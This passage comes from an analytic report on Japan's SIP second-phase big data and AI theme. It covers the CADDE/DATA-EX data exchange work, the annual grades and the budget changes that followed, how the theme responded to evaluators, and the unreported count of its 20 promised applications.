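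In *DATA-EXの展開にむけて* (2024), Koshizuka, by then the alliance's chair, set out four requirements for a data space. Data must stay with their owners, different systems must be able to work together, owners must be able to control and trace their data, and participants must be able to trust each other and the data. CADDE had much the same aims. He also presented a Japanese hub for the association behind IDS and an international test bed for data space technology, so work on links with Europe continued after SIP.

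There is less evidence of everyday use. Anzai's report shows planned connections to data platforms in Tokyo and Osaka, the Osaka Expo and many local governments, but there appear to be no public figures for how many organisations were using CADDE or DATA-EX in 2025 or 2026. The closest evidence is *Digital ecosystem on the DPI* (2025), by Kenji Hiramoto of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government-funded body. Hiramoto includes DATA-EX in a group of Japanese and European services and tools that he describes as already in practical use and spreading, but he does not say how much each is used.

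The alliance is still active. In its March 2026 report to the Digital Agency, it says it manages recommended software for local data platforms, runs seminars and surveys how municipalities use the platforms. This work involves likely users of CADDE, but the Digital Agency prepared the recommended software separately, so a city that installs it is not necessarily using CADDE.

Larger bodies now also work in the alliance's field. In June 2025 the government and industry set up a council to promote data exchange and avoid paying for the same systems twice. According to the Digital Agency's March 2026 slides, the agency, IPA and the business federation Keidanren run the council's secretariat, and IPA is the main body for carrying out the government's plans. The alliance is one of the council's several private members.

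Other projects have taken up some of the problems CADDE was meant to solve. Hiramoto lists carbon footprint data and digital product passports among the uses of the Ouranos Ecosystem, an industry ministry initiative for sharing data between companies. Koshizuka used carbon data from suppliers to illustrate why Japanese manufacturers needed data exchange. Ouranos and CADDE could still work together, and Hiramoto argues that connecting the platforms is the next step.

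## How the government judged the work and moved its money

The government graded the theme every year, giving it a B+ for fiscal 2018 and an A for each of the next four years, including the final evaluation in March 2023. Officially, the grade determined how the next year's budget could change, but the Governing Board had plenty of freedom in practice. Some of the theme's largest budget increases had little to do with its grades.

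### How each review worked

A review took about four months, according to the Cabinet Office's timetable for fiscal 2021. In November and December, Anzai assessed the theme, and NEDO arranged a peer review by outside specialists. A working group of evaluators considered each theme in January and settled its opinions in early February. The Governing Board then decided the grades and the next year's budgets.

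The same working group judged themes ranging from AI to deep-sea mining. In the final year it had 14 members, mostly academics, lawyers and people from industry, and it dealt with this theme and two others on the same day. It must have relied heavily on the peer reviewers for technical detail. NEDO both organised the peer review and managed the projects, so the process was not fully independent.

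For fiscal 2021, evaluators scored each theme out of 315 points, according to 内閣府's *令和３年度 SIP第２期課題評価結果を踏まえた令和４年度予算配分の方針等について* (2022). The likelihood of putting results into use counted most, at 60 points. Meeting the year's goals was worth 50 points, and the prospect of meeting the final goals was worth 40. Productivity and the number of applications were not scored separately, though evaluators could presumably consider both under the final goals.

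The board used seven grades, each with its own budget rule.

| Grade | Official meaning, shortened | Next year's budget |
|---|---|---|
| S | Extremely ambitious goals met, results far above expectations | Up to 50% more |
| AA | Goals met by a wide margin, results above expectations | Up to 30% more |
| A+ | Goals met, results above expectations | Up to 10% more |
| A | Goals and progress broadly appropriate, results as planned | No increase |
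| A− | Goals or progress inadequate, results below plan | "−10% or below" |
| B+ | Goals or progress very inadequate, results far below plan | "−30% or below" |
| B | Major improvement needed | Consider ending the theme |

The rules for A− and B+ are ambiguous. Read literally, they require cuts of at least 10% for an A− and 30% for a B+. Yet in March 2022 the board cut the budget of an A− theme, on farming and biotechnology, by only 3% from that year's baseline.

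The A grade was also partly relative. For fiscal 2021, the average score was 67.9% of the available points, and the board set the A band around it, from 57.5% to 77.5%. A theme with an average score would therefore get an A however good or bad the average was, even though an A officially meant "results as planned".

### A poor start

This theme received a B+ for fiscal 2018, and only one of the eleven themes graded did worse. The research had barely begun, and NEDO records no papers or patent applications for that year, so the grade was largely an assessment of the plan.

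In 内閣府's *平成30年度 SIP第2期 課題評価結果* (2019), the evaluators welcomed the aim of close cooperation between people and AI, and expected data exchange to have wide benefits. But they found the theme's strands largely separate and asked what it gained by combining them. They also asked how the results would reach users and whether those results would make Japan more competitive.

The evaluators thought human interaction technology should draw on the needs of a wider range of users, because its applications were mainly in care and learning. They found both the need for automatic negotiation and its users unclear. They also wanted more start-ups and stronger support for Anzai from sub-directors. They called the content of NEDO's peer review extremely inadequate.

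Read literally, a B+ meant a budget of at most 2.1 billion yen, at least 30% below the first year's 3 billion. On the day it decided the grade, the board allocated only 840 million yen, a cut of 72%, as shown in 内閣府's *平成31年度戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（ＳＩＰ）の実施方針* (2019). In June it raised the allocation to 2.03 billion yen, about 32% below the first year's budget. There appears to be no public explanation for the change.

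### An A and a smaller budget

A year later the evaluators were much more positive. They described all three continuing strands as central to AI and thought the work was new and useful by international standards. The board raised the grade to A but still cut the budget by 5%. It did so because the evaluators had given the theme relatively low scores and because it wanted Anzai to concentrate on fewer projects. The farming and biotechnology theme received the same treatment.

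The rule allowed this, since an A prevented an increase but not a cut. The board allocated 1.9285 billion yen for fiscal 2020, exactly 5% below 2.03 billion.

The evaluators' comments help explain the low scores. They thought much of the human interaction work still looked like collecting training data and developing separate pieces of AI. The theme's leaders recognised that contracts, regulation and business habits could get in the way, but had mostly chosen to start with what they could do immediately. The evaluators also objected that the theme measured progress by activities such as data collection instead of by social and economic needs. Five months later, in July 2020, the Cabinet Office promised new indicators.

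### The stage gate of 2020

Before the mid-term evaluation for fiscal 2020, each program director had to put every project in their theme through a stage gate, a review at which projects are continued, merged or stopped. The main test was whether a credible organisation could form to put the result into use. Projects without that prospect could not continue, even if the research was good.

In 内閣府's *令和2年度 SIP第2期 課題評価結果* (2021), the evaluators again gave the theme an A. They approved of Anzai's selection and of concentrating on human interaction and data exchange. They also credited the theme with narrowing its work by comparing it with foreign research.

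The clearest change after the stage gate was the end of public funding for automatic negotiation. The evaluation does not list rejected projects, however, and it is not clear that negotiation failed the test. The evaluators praised all three strands, including negotiation, for showing how they would organise the move into practical use. The negotiation partners then continued with their own money, so the government may have stopped paying because they could continue without it. That would be a reasonable use of a stage gate, but it differs from ending work that has no route to users.

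The evaluators still had basic business questions about the surviving strands. They asked where emotion recognition would be useful and who would pay to keep the human interaction consortium going. For data exchange, they asked what users would gain from each new version of the connector and how the builders would fund its maintenance.

Companies were contributing more by this stage. Five of the twelve themes had reached the government's 50% mark for matching funds, up from two a year earlier. The board considered matching unsuitable for four other themes and applied it only to selected projects in three more, so this theme was probably one of the five.

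### Where the extra money came from

The theme's A grade for fiscal 2020 did not change its opening budget for fiscal 2021, which the Cabinet Office's *令和３年度戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）の実施方針* (2021) lists as 1.929 billion yen. NEDO's total for fiscal 2021 is about 420 million yen higher, presumably because the theme was awarded more money during the year.

One of these awards, made in November 2021, was 90 million yen. Three themes had asked for 245 million yen in total, but the board had 227 million left. Evaluators voted on whether each request deserved money, and the board used the votes to rank the requests. A theme could therefore get more money through a persuasive extra proposal, without a better annual grade.

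The theme received another A for fiscal 2021. The evaluators described it as something of a flagship for SIP and praised the sub-directors' grasp of the work. They were less impressed by the theme's plans for getting companies to adopt the technology.

Under the rule, an A should have meant no increase for fiscal 2022, and the board started every theme from a baseline 8% lower. The Cabinet Office attributed this to the shorter final research year, unspent money from earlier years and the need to pay for feasibility studies for SIP's third phase. This theme's baseline was about 1.775 billion yen, but 内閣府's *令和４年度戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）の実施方針* (2022) gives 2.135 billion.

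Assuming the board made no other adjustments, the gap of about 360 million was extra money for data exchange. The evaluators had separately approved a proposal to connect more data systems, including those of other SIP themes.

| Year reviewed | Grade | Next year's opening budget (million yen) | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | B+ | 2,030, after an initial 840 | Poor grade |
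| 2019 | A | 1,928.5 | 5% cut to encourage fewer projects |
| 2020 | A | 1,929 | No change |
| 2021 | A | 2,135 | 8% lower baseline, then extra for data exchange |

In May 2022 the board added another 300 million yen to help smart cities and rural areas share data and services, as set out in 内閣府's *戦略的イノベーション創造プログラム（SIP）（令和３年度補正予算措置分）の実施方針* (2022). It is unclear whether NEDO's five-year total includes this sum.

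The grades clearly affected funding at first, when the largest cut followed the B+. From fiscal 2020, they explain only one small cut. The increases came from separate requests, and the largest identifiable increases went to data exchange.

### How the theme responded to criticism

Peer review improved fastest, with the evaluators' rating rising from extremely inadequate to excellent within a year. NEDO had brought in separate specialists for human interaction and for the other two strands, as well as reviewers who looked across both groups. In the next review, the evaluators still suggested adding a woman to the human interaction panel to broaden its view.

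The management also became stronger. Kanemura had become a sub-director by May 2021, according to the attendance list in 内閣府's *SIP「ビッグデータ・ＡＩを活用したサイバー空間基盤技術」第五回推進委員会 議事要旨* (2021). Washio, whose negotiation strand had ended, was no longer on the list.

To address doubts about practical use, the theme named people responsible for social implementation, set up the human interaction consortium and arranged for the Data Society Alliance to take over CADDE. The final evaluators thought these arrangements thorough, but the arrangements did not show that the work had customers. In March 2022 the evaluators had recommended showing at least one outside organisation using the human interaction platform by the end of the following fiscal year. The final evaluation mentions no such case, and the evaluators still wanted more organisations to take part.

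They had also asked the alliance to set up a team quickly to manage, operate and extend CADDE. The evaluators thought the connector would be harder to spread because many fields in Japan already had their own data systems. In the final evaluation, they judged that data exchange was close to real operation but still wanted a clearer account of what people would gain from it.

The theme made the least progress on the first criticism, about its separate strands. In 2019 the evaluators wanted to see more benefit from running them together. Four years later they found that the theme had good conditions for such benefits but had not always achieved them, either between its own projects or with the rest of SIP.

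### What the final A means

The final evaluation, 内閣府's *令和４年度 SIP 第２期 最終課題評価結果* (2023), is favourable overall. The evaluators concluded that the theme had met its research goals and exceeded some of them, and that both remaining strands were approaching world level. They credited the human interaction work with helping start-ups grow, but thought some of its applications were still far from real use. They also suggested that the theme could have made more use of basic technology, such as language processing, from other national projects.

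All twelve themes received an A, so the grade does not show whether this theme did better or worse than the others. The photonics and quantum theme, whose quantum cryptography was already in use, got the same grade as the deep-sea theme, for which the evaluators saw no clear prospect of practical use yet. The board also had no next-year budget to decide, so it had less practical reason to grade the themes differently.

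The written comments are more useful, but they rarely include figures. The evaluators did not say which research goals the theme had exceeded or which foreign work they compared it with, although a year earlier they had asked for more concrete international benchmarks.

### Has anyone counted the 20 applications?

There appears to be no public count of how many of the 20 promised applications were delivered. Anzai's March 2023 report to the board repeats the target, including the 10% productivity gain, and presents products and launch dates. Neither that report nor the final evaluation gives a total or a measured productivity gain for any of the products.

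A rough count from Anzai's report gives about 13 human interaction products, most of them not yet on sale, if each of Allm's five AI modules and each of aba's three systems is counted separately. For data exchange, the report mainly shows systems that CADDE could connect to. Reaching 20 would require counting each planned connection as a "practical application", which would be a very loose use of the term, and nobody appears to have published a productivity gain for those connections.

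The government awarded its final grade without publishing the result for this target, which is a serious gap in the evaluation. The target was the theme's only overall numerical goal, and in 2019 the evaluators had told every SIP theme to adopt a shared goal, preferably with numbers, so that people could tell whether the theme had succeeded.

### Follow-up and lessons for the third phase

The final evaluation called for the Cabinet Office to use its system of follow-up surveys and evaluations, bring the program directors and other participants together regularly, and look for improvements where progress was slow. It also called for the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation to seek help from ministries and industry when new rules or standards were needed.

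No follow-up evaluation from 2024 to 2026 appears to be public for this theme. One may still come, since the board expected projects to reach practical use within five years of the end of funding, or by March 2028. For now, readers have to rely on what companies and the Data Society Alliance publish about their own work.

The government accepted that it had not prepared SIP's second phase thoroughly enough, and it changed how it runs the programme. For the third phase, which began in fiscal 2023, it chose candidate themes by working backwards from the society it wanted, then used feasibility studies to test both the technology and the business case. It also expected themes to have a plan for practical use from the start. The board's evaluation guidelines require themes to cover business, regulation, public acceptance and skills as well as technology.

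Users also gained a formal role in evaluation. In the final evaluation of the second phase, evaluators said peer review should balance the views of technology suppliers and users. The mid-term evaluation that the Cabinet Office reported in February 2026 included a separate user review of whether plans for practical use were realistic. The peer and user reviews were then both used in the stage-gate decision on which projects should continue.
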